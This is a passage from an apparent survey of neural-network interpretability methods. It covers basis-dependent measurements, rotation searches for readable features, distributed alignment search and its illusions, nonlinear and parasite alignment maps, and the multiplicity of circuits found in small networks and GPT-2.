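Even a number that seems unrelated to legibility can depend on the basis. Researchers often summarize a layer by the number of directions that its activations substantially use, and parallel analysis is a standard way to choose that number. Let X be the matrix of activations for n tokens, with a row for each token, a column for each coordinate, and each column's mean subtracted. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/n, called the observed spectrum, measure the variance along each principal component.

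The analyst shuffles each column separately to see which eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's values but removes any relationship between coordinates. Repeating it many times gives a reference distribution for each eigenvalue. The analyst then keeps components in order, starting with the largest eigenvalue, and stops before the first one whose eigenvalue doesn't exceed the 95th percentile of its reference distribution.

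*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) proves that the resulting count depends on the coordinates. Shuffling preserves the diagonal of S and makes the other entries zero on average. Rotating the data changes that diagonal but not the observed spectrum.

If two coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, the observed eigenvalues are also 4 and 1. Shuffling doesn't change the variances, so the largest reference eigenvalue is never below 4, and parallel analysis keeps no components. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, but the observed eigenvalues are still 4 and 1. After shuffling, the reference eigenvalues are now close to 2.5. With 192 tokens, the threshold for the first component is about 2.85, so parallel analysis keeps one component.

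A different reference would not entirely solve the problem. Karasan proves that no procedure that builds its reference from X alone can simultaneously preserve the distribution of values in each coordinate (its marginal), rotate along with the data, and remove the covariance between coordinates. A rotation can point the first axis in any direction, so a procedure that preserves the first coordinate's values in every rotated system also preserves the distribution of the data along every direction. Those distributions together determine the whole cloud of points. The reference must therefore be the original data, possibly with its rows reordered, and it has the same covariance.

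Any such procedure has to give up at least one requirement:

| Reference | Preserves each coordinate's values | Rotates with the data | Changes the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column separately | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shuffle whole rows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaussian noise with the same total variance | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof uses all rotations, so it applies to models with RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, which allows fewer rotations, Karasan constructs a separate example in which a permitted rotation changes the count from zero to one. The theorem may not apply to a reference that uses outside data.

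Karasan then tested whether the problem matters in practice, using a pipeline that checks whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline uses parallel analysis to choose a subspace from the passage's activations, then measures how much of the answer's activations lies in it. A passage counts as containing the evidence if this score exceeds a threshold. Karasan tested five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on three retrieval domains (company filings, research papers and Wikipedia). Rotating each model five times gave 75 comparisons across the three domains, each between an original and a rotated model on 100 passages. The rotated models produced the same text as the originals on the test prompts, and Karasan kept the original thresholds.

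In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages and the decision changed for 26%. The median change in the number was 2, on a typical count of 39. Parallel analysis uses random shuffles, so Karasan also reran it with a new seed on the unrotated activations of four of the models. This changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the decisions.

The full pipeline divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which can change the observed spectrum after a rotation. A further control only centered the coordinates. The observed spectrum then stayed the same, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed, so the shuffled reference must have caused those changes. The instability also persisted in all 72 combinations of settings that Karasan tried.

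The 26% figure may partly reflect the fixed thresholds. Each question came with one passage that contained the evidence and one that did not, and rotation changed which one scored higher in a median of only 10% of questions. So some decisions probably changed because both scores crossed a threshold chosen for the original coordinates. Recalibrating the thresholds might fix those cases, but an analyst would have to know that someone had rotated the model, as engineers may do before quantizing it.

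Karasan's data give some support to the argument that analysts should use the model's own coordinates because training singles them out. Rotation lowered the count in 5,025 of 7,500 cases and raised it in 1,238, so the original coordinates do seem to differ systematically from the rotated ones. However, Karasan cautions that the direction of the change may be specific to the kind of rotation used.

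However, the dependence on coordinates had no visible benefit. Karasan compared the pipeline's score with two scores that do not change under rotation. The comparison used the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the evidence scores higher than one without it. The median AUROC was 0.703 for the pipeline's score and 0.697 and 0.712 for the other two. The model's probability for the correct answer, which requires no internal measurement, had an AUROC of 0.689.

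### Searches for sparse interactions

Karasan's rotations were random, but a researcher can also search for the rotation that makes a network easiest to read. One common target is sparse interaction, where each feature in a layer affects only a few features in the next.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) adapts the interaction basis to this purpose by using a layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. The other steps are the same. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that when the layers are linear, each feature in this basis affects at most one feature in the next layer. This holds even for random weights, so sparse interactions alone are not evidence of learning.

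A better test uses the fact that one layer's output is the next layer's input. For three consecutive layers X, Y and Z, one can search for rotations that make the effect of X on Y sparse, and separately for rotations that make the effect of Y on Z sparse. Each search gives a basis for Y. If certain directions in Y are the variables of the computation, the two bases should mostly agree.

Linear layers with random weights show why this is useful. Both searches succeed perfectly but give unrelated bases for Y. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical direction from one basis would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with its closest match in the other. Close agreement would therefore be unlikely to happen by chance.

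The test works only if the search is limited to rotations. If any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, every chain of invertible linear layers can pass it. We can choose any basis for the last layer and give each earlier layer the basis that its weights map onto the next layer's basis, which makes every interaction the identity matrix. Agreement is also weaker evidence if Y has a ReLU, since both searches may return the unit axes. Disagreement doesn't prove that either basis is meaningless, because a layer may compute several variables that the next layer uses only in combination.

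### Searches tested on more than readability

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, searched the weights of single neurons in two language models for directions associated with a few related words. Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They used the kurtosis of these scores as a proxy for readability, since it is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. Their method, ROTATE, rotates a neuron's weight vector to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving away from the original vector. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, giving 50 directions for each weight vector.

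A rotation can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty keeps the result related to the neuron. The search often converged on "glitch tokens", which appeared rarely in the model's training data and have embeddings of extreme size. These tokens produce a high kurtosis whatever the neuron does, and Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude the known ones before the method worked properly.

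They also ran a test that directions with high kurtosis would not automatically pass. A language model described each direction from its top tokens and the text that matched it best, then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. FastICA, which also maximizes kurtosis, scored only 25%, so kurtosis by itself was not a sufficient proxy for readability.

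Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single directions from the neurons' weights. Removing the direction that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing another direction left it nearly unchanged. Some of this difference is built into the test, because the researchers assigned each input to the direction with the largest inner product. The results for output weights do not have this problem. Removing a direction made its top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the weights, while removing a different direction from the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent.

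Four runs from different seeds found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. This suggests that the directions don't depend much on the seed, but a search that always ended at the same glitch token would also give consistent results. Kurtosis in another model, OLMo-2, was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, which is a better sign that there was structure to find.

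In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the top tokens for the directions ROTATE found were outside the top 200 for the neuron's own weights. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about where a randomly chosen token would fall. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE does more than reorder the obvious tokens. We would also expect this result if the search had introduced many of the tokens itself, although a mixture of tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses could give a similar median.

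Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotated a language model's residual stream and divided the new coordinates into blocks. They chose the rotation so that each activation had a close neighbour within every block. If a block held one variable with one value at a time, such as the previous word, its activations would lie along a limited number of lines, so neighbours would be close. A block that mixed two unrelated variables would spread the activations out. Huang and Hahn did not select for readability or, as some other methods do, specify an algorithm for the rotation to match.

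Huang and Hahn tested the blocks using circuits that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2 small, including one for the task about Mary and John. These circuits indicate what information is present at a given layer. They swapped one block at a time between inputs that differed in that information, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block accounts for all of it. The average was 0.71 for the learned rotation, 0.56 for blocks built from SAE features, and 0.21 for both a random rotation and the model's original coordinates.

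The last two figures contrast with AlexNet. In a residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates, the original axes were no better than random ones. This result concerns concentration rather than legibility, but it fits what Godfrey and colleagues found without the ReLU.

The 0.71 is probably somewhat too high, because Huang and Hahn tuned the method's settings on these same tests. The circuits are also explanations from earlier work rather than known facts about GPT-2, and other analyses of the same task have given conflicting accounts.

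Huang and Hahn had no detailed circuits for larger models to compare against, so they used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. One prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then had the model complete the same sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed such prompts about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn replaced one block with its values from a prompt about an invented person, the model followed the prompt every time, as if what it had learned about the subject were gone. Replacing the same block in a way that should disrupt only the use of the prompt did not have this effect. Another block showed the opposite pattern.

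Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of the smaller blocks. Their search did not reward readability, so it could return unreadable blocks as easily as readable ones. This makes the readable blocks better evidence about the model.

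## Experiments that search for a mapping to a chosen algorithm

Huang and Hahn looked for structure in a network without specifying it in advance. Many researchers instead write down an algorithm that the network might be using, then search for coordinates in which the network behaves as the algorithm does. The algorithm predicts what will happen when someone changes one of its intermediate values, so researchers can test it by experiment instead of judging how well it reads. But a flexible search may also succeed for algorithms that the network doesn't use.

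### Testing a network against an algorithm

These tests use the framework of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this framework to an old philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping between the states of the system and the states of the computation that continues to hold as both change over time. Many philosophers then concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that such mappings are too easy to find. Causal abstraction also requires the mapping to pair interventions on the system with interventions on the computation, and the states of the system and the computation must still match under the mapping after each intervention.

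*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the addition of two-digit numbers as an example. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and sets a carry to 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but replace its carry with the one from 18 + 11, it returns 81. A network that uses a carry should also return 81 when we replace the part of its activations that stores the carry with its value from 18 + 11.

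Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding that part. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines it, DAS learns an orthogonal matrix and matches a variable of the algorithm with a few of the rotated coordinates:

1. The researcher chooses a variable (here the carry), a layer, and the number k of rotated coordinates that will represent the variable.
2. The program runs the network on a base input (27 + 64) and a source input (18 + 11), and rotates the layer's activations for both.
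3. It replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, undoes the rotation, and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, 81, and adjusts the rotation to make that output more likely. The network's own weights stay the same.

After working through many such pairs, the researcher tests the rotation on new ones. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on these new pairs after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the example, 81 counts as a match, while 91 and 80 do not.

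Even a low IIA can overstate how well a rotation works. When the base and the source have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change in the output, so swapping a coordinate that doesn't affect the network's output gives the right answer. If half of the test pairs match in carry, a rotation that isolates such a coordinate scores about 50%.

### A swap that opens an unused pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

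h = (x, 0, x), and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is always x and comes entirely from h₃. The first unit also holds x, but it is causally disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant units. The base has the value 1/√2 along v and the source has 5/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

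| What we swap | Hidden layer after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two inputs differ in h₁. The swap along v changes h₂ by half of that difference, and the output weights then double the change. An IIA test gives the same result for this swap as for a swap of h₃. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

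However, they also point out that in this network the label depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the hidden layer so that v becomes the third axis, the network is

h′ = (1.22x, 0, 0.71x), and y = 0·h′₁ + 1.73·h′₂ + 1.41·h′₃

The rotated network again has a disconnected unit, a dormant unit and a unit that carries the signal, which is now v. The original h₃ is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant units. Both networks compute the same function, so there is no more reason to call one direction real than the other. Makelov and colleagues argue that this symmetry doesn't extend to their experiments on real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream.

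Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search GPT-2 small for a single direction that encodes which of two names, Mary or John, comes first. They then swapped the value along that direction between prompts and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name this removed. Removing 100% would leave the model with no preference on average. One search covered the hidden units of a feed-forward block, and earlier researchers had attributed no significant role in the task to that block. Swapping along the direction it found removed 46.7% of the preference, even though swapping all of the block's hidden units slightly strengthened it. At least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers kept only the component of the direction that does affect the output, the swap removed 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual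 stream removed 140.7%, and its corresponding component still removed 127.5%.

These results fit the toy network well. Unlike the direction in the residual stream, the direction in the feed-forward block got most of its effect from a component that the model's later layers can't read.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Inputs can make activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good representation should avoid those directions.

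To show that the test for illusions is faulty, they apply it to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The component of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this component changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test.

This figure depends on the length of the component. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length 1, and if we scale the component to that length, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make h₃ look worse, but here it removes the problem. The toy network is still too small for this test to separate v from h₃, because the output weights read only one direction. Both therefore have the same component after scaling, and both pass. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the later weights read up to 768 dimensions of the block.

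Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if swapping it removes half of the model's preference, even if that rarely changes the answer. Their argument is reasonable, but a researcher who required a high IIA would not have been misled here.

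The more basic disagreement is about the purpose of an explanation. Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it lets a researcher control the network and predict the results of interventions. By that standard, v is as good as h₃. They concede that cases like those of Makelov and colleagues will be common in feed-forward blocks, and that the toy network supports more than one abstraction, which they connect to the lack of a preferred basis in linear algebra. If so, a high IIA can show that a direction is useful for controlling a network without showing that the network normally uses it.

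### A map can do the algorithm's work

DAS searches only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other invertible maps between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. Such a map is an alignment map, and a nonlinear one can itself perform part of the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with four bits. The task is to decide whether the equalities a₁ = a₂ and a₃ = a₄ have the same truth value. One algorithm stores the two truth values as b₁ and b₂, then compares them. A different circuit stores b₁ and the final result d, then copies d to the output. An invertible map makes this circuit look like the algorithm by setting b₂ to 1 when b₁ and d are equal and to 0 otherwise.

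For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the circuit stores b₁ = 1 and d = 0, so the map gives b₂ = 0. If we swap in b₁ = 0 from another input, b₁ and b₂ are equal, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Mapping back to the circuit's variables gives d = 1, which the circuit copies to the output. The prediction is correct, as it would be for every other swap. But the map computes the comparison between b₁ and b₂, since the circuit only copies d after this layer.

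Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible for almost any network. For any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that solves the same task, there is an invertible map with perfect IIA if:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images;
- every layer is input-injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations;
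- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without a tie;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer; and
- the network gives the right output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights are input-injective with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state.

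To construct the map, the proof first gives each activation vector that can occur a code in which every coordinate, on its own, identifies the vector. This is possible because the vectors are countable and the real numbers are not. A swap then produces a code with some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and this mixed code determines what the algorithm would output for the combination.

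In the second step, the map sends each swapped code back to an activation vector that makes the network produce the corresponding output. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many vectors produce each output. Each code can therefore have its own vector, so the map remains invertible.

The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output, so perfect IIA is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. But the theorem establishes only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn one from a reasonable amount of data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

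### Experiments with more powerful maps

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three types of map. The identity map leaves the coordinates unchanged and selects individual units. The linear map is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix), as in DAS. For nonlinear maps they used a RevNet, an invertible neural network that becomes more powerful with more or wider layers.

The first experiment used a version of the four-bit task, called hierarchical equality, in which each bit is replaced by a vector of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third. A researcher using DAS might conclude that the equalities are stored early in the network. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer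 suggested a location. The most powerful maps still reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights.

One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector and computes the answer from it, did not fit under any type of map. Its IIA stayed at about 50%. Because the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist, Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA on the training data. The RevNet did not exceed 55% there with 1.28 million training examples, but it exceeded 99% with only 1,000. It could apparently memorize a small training set but not a large one, so the maps people can train in practice are less able to make an arbitrary algorithm fit than the theorem implies.

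They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Only the two largest models learned the task. But with nonlinear maps, all four sizes reached 100% IIA when their weights were still random.

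A model with random weights can't do this task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. The map's training loss for the smallest random model also suggests this. It stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly, which can happen when a neural network learns a task.

### Evidence that the trained network still matters

In some of the same experiments, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on sentences they had not used to train the maps. The maps generalized to these sentences, which shows that the maps depended on more than memorized examples.

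Simpler maps could also reach a perfect IIA as the language model learned. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect throughout training, even with the initial random weights. A four-layer RevNet was nearly as good, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise at around step 3,000. The simplest map that reaches a perfect IIA therefore gives some indication of whether the model has learned the task, even though a perfect IIA from an eight-layer map doesn't show this.

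Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read this as support for linear representations, but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. A perfect IIA was then as easy to get from a random model as from a trained one, so it was no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also ran a stricter test of generalization, in which the test sentences used entirely different names. Even complex maps failed on the random model in this test, while on the trained model nonlinear maps still reached a perfect IIA and linear maps did reasonably well. A perfect IIA with new names was therefore good evidence that training had produced something relevant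 to the task.

Deciding between two algorithms that a trained network might be using is harder. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm, And-Or-And, first computes "p and q" and "q and r". Another, And-Or, first computes q and "p or r", then checks that both are true. The two algorithms always give the same output. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to store one algorithm's variables in the second layer, then looked for both algorithms there.

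| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA with identity or linear maps | IIA with nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | About 100% | About 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | About 75% | Almost as high as for And-Or-And |
| And-Or | And-Or | About 100% | About 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | About 65% | About 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while nonlinear maps made the wrong one look about as good. Testing on held-out inputs did not prevent this error. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for preferring linear maps. However, training had placed the variables in particular units, where a linear map could easily find them, so we can't infer what would happen in a network that stores its variables nonlinearly.

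### Attempts to limit the map

Restricting the search to linear maps therefore helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that it is not enough. Their argument extends the one about disconnected and dormant units. Suppose a language model has a direction g whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and an unrelated direction s that makes the next verb plural when its value is positive. For both "The man" and "The woman", s is −3, so the verb is singular.

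A researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs. If the researcher rotates the coordinates and swaps the value along a single direction, s can rise by at most half the difference in g, from −3 to −2, and the verb stays singular. But a general linear map can use the coordinates p = g and q = s − 3g. For "The man", p is −1 and q is 0. If the researcher replaces p with 1, its value for "The woman", and converts back, s becomes q + 3p = 3 and the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts.

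They call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, provided the inputs form tight enough clusters. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter assumptions. Unlike in the example of Makelov and colleagues, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, and the model may use both, though not together.

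To test this in practice, they combined a rotation with an arbitrary linear change to only two rotated coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the carry in two-digit addition, which rotations alone had failed to find. The carry had been proposed in a benchmark as a plausible part of how models add, so a researcher could easily have accepted this result.

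Two further checks suggested that the carry was a parasite. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing a random subspace. This alone is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also moved activations within the subspace and found that the output changed along a direction perpendicular to the one along which the inputs differed. The subject's grammatical number is a genuine feature, and in its case singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The model could still represent a carry nonlinearly, but the high IIA was not evidence that it did.

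*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts maps differently, using linear maps that cannot make any vector longer. This would rule out the factor of 3 in the verb example, but a limit on length depends on the units of measurement. A ReLU unit's activations can be shrunk a hundredfold without changing the network's function, but a map then has to multiply by 100 to recover the old values. The limit makes more sense in a residual stream with RMSNorm, where only rotations can be applied without changing the function. Even there, it doesn't guarantee a unique map.

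*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three safeguards against maps made complex enough to pass the tests. Each variable of the algorithm must correspond to a separate group of variables in the system, the tests penalize maps that ignore causal influences, and some interventions change several variables at once. According to the paper, these safeguards "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that an abstraction of a network can be carried over to any reparameterized version of that network, and that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

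One could instead allow any map but penalize complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes. Some controlled for how much a probe could memorize, and others plotted its accuracy against its complexity or measured its description length, but they never settled the debate. Description length at least measures a map's size and its errors in the same unit, bits. Penalizing it would also exclude the lookup table in the theorem, because a table that stores the answer for every swap is no shorter than a list of those answers.

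But penalizing complex maps mainly rules out memorization. In the four-bit example, the map passed the test by making a single comparison, which almost any reasonable penalty would allow. In general, a map that itself performs the algorithm needs to be only about as complex as the algorithm. A penalty is therefore least likely to rule out such a map when the algorithm is simple, and simple algorithms are also the ones that readers find easiest to understand.

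## Exhaustive and repeated searches for circuits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for almost any algorithm, but their theorem doesn't establish how many explanations researchers would find with ordinary methods. In a network with a few neurons, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Language models are too large for this, so researchers repeat the search with different seeds, prompts or penalties and compare the results.

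### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

In one approach, researchers first listed every possible circuit in a network that computes XOR. For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR without error. They found 85 circuits that did. To interpret a circuit, they gave each neuron a cut-off that turns its activation into 0 or 1, and a logic gate that produces those values from the neuron's inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

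In the other approach, they started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. After discarding mappings that were only restricted versions of others, they had 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 interpretations. The interpretations come from different choices of cut-off for the neurons' activations. One neuron in that circuit separates equal inputs from unequal ones at a cut-off of 0.151, but at 0.397 it separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other three. A researcher could therefore say that the neuron detects equality or that it computes AND, and could build a correct account of XOR around either statement.

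The ambiguity is smaller than the number 24 suggests, because the 24 interpretations use only six different sets of cut-offs. They otherwise differ only in what a gate would do with inputs it never receives. For example, suppose a neuron receives "not both" from one neuron and "neither" from another. It never receives 0 from the first and 1 from the second, because if neither input is 1, they are not both 1. Two gates that differ only in that case pass the test for interpretations equally well. An intervention could distinguish them by creating that case, but the test did not include interventions.

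### Larger networks, more tasks and sparser circuits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because the researchers only had time to examine circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

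Training a network on several tasks instead reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the network learned up to four logic gates at once, with no significant change beyond that. This may be because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks but are also far larger, and we can't tell from these experiments whether the number of tasks or the size has the stronger effect. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

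Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for using one more node. Even a unique sparsest circuit could be interpreted in several ways, since the circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59. The network also may not compute its output with a small circuit, because its training did not reward using few neurons.

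### Searching GPT-2 for circuits that differ

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits in GPT-2 small that perform the same task with as few shared connections as possible. They divided the model into about 32,500 edges, each of which carries the output of one component to another. To test a circuit, they set every other edge to zero. (They call a subgraph that works under this condition a sheaf.)

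In their method, each edge e has a trainable number l_e. The higher its sigmoid, σ(l_e), the more likely the search is to keep the edge. The search minimizes

L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The fidelity term is low when the circuit performs the task, and the completeness term is low when the rest of the model can't perform it. The other two terms are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all edges

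L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over edges in an earlier circuit

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. In effect, every edge has a price of λ_s, and an edge that an earlier circuit used costs λ_o more.

For the task about Mary and John, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges across the two circuits, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap was only about twice the level expected by chance. On grammar tasks and a code-completion task, the IoU was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the overlap penalty, two runs with different seeds on the Mary and John task produced circuits with an IoU of 18.5%.

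Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges on average and were 99.6% accurate. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. This is a strict measure of agreement, because even if each run had a 90% chance of finding a certain edge, all 20 would find it only 12% of the time.

The 11 shared edges alone were more than 90% accurate, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit added less than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be partly noise, in which case the low IoU mostly measures disagreement about edges that hardly affect accuracy.

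### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues tested combinations of the 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. Its edges run from the words of the prompt to the model's first feed-forward block, from that block to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output.

In this circuit, the prompt reaches only the head's values, which determine what the head passes on. It doesn't reach the queries and keys, which determine how much the head attends to each word, so the head should give equal weight to every word so far. The researchers who first mapped this task in GPT-2 found that this head lowers the score of the names it attends to. With equal weights, it would lower the repeated name's score twice as much as that of the other name, which is the right answer. If the circuit works this way, it solves the task by counting names, with an attention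 pattern that the full model doesn't use. Its accuracy would then show that three edges can do the task, but not that GPT-2 does it that way.

Chen and colleagues were more interested in whether the three edges are essential. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above when they removed any one of them from the full model, but fell to about 31%, worse than guessing between the names, when they removed any two. This is strange for a chain of three edges, because removing one edge already stops the chain from carrying anything from the prompt to the output.

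A search that could not use any of the three edges failed to find a circuit above 80% accuracy. The same search succeeded when the researchers split the prompts by whether the repeated name comes first or second, and looked for a separate circuit for each group. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only if one treats all the prompts as one task.

However, separating the prompts also makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second, the answer is always the first name in the prompt, and a circuit can find it without detecting which name was repeated. The circuits that avoid the three edges may therefore be solving a simpler problem, so they are weak evidence that a circuit can perform the original task without those edges.

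### Why so many circuits might exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's output scores and these contributions add up, two circuits with different edges behave alike when their contributions have nearly the same sum.

Let D be the number of scores that a circuit has to match over all the prompts, and suppose no edge changes any score by more than B. The contributions of s edges to one score then add up to something between −sB and sB. If we divide this range into steps of size δ, the number of possible combinations of steps is at most

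K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

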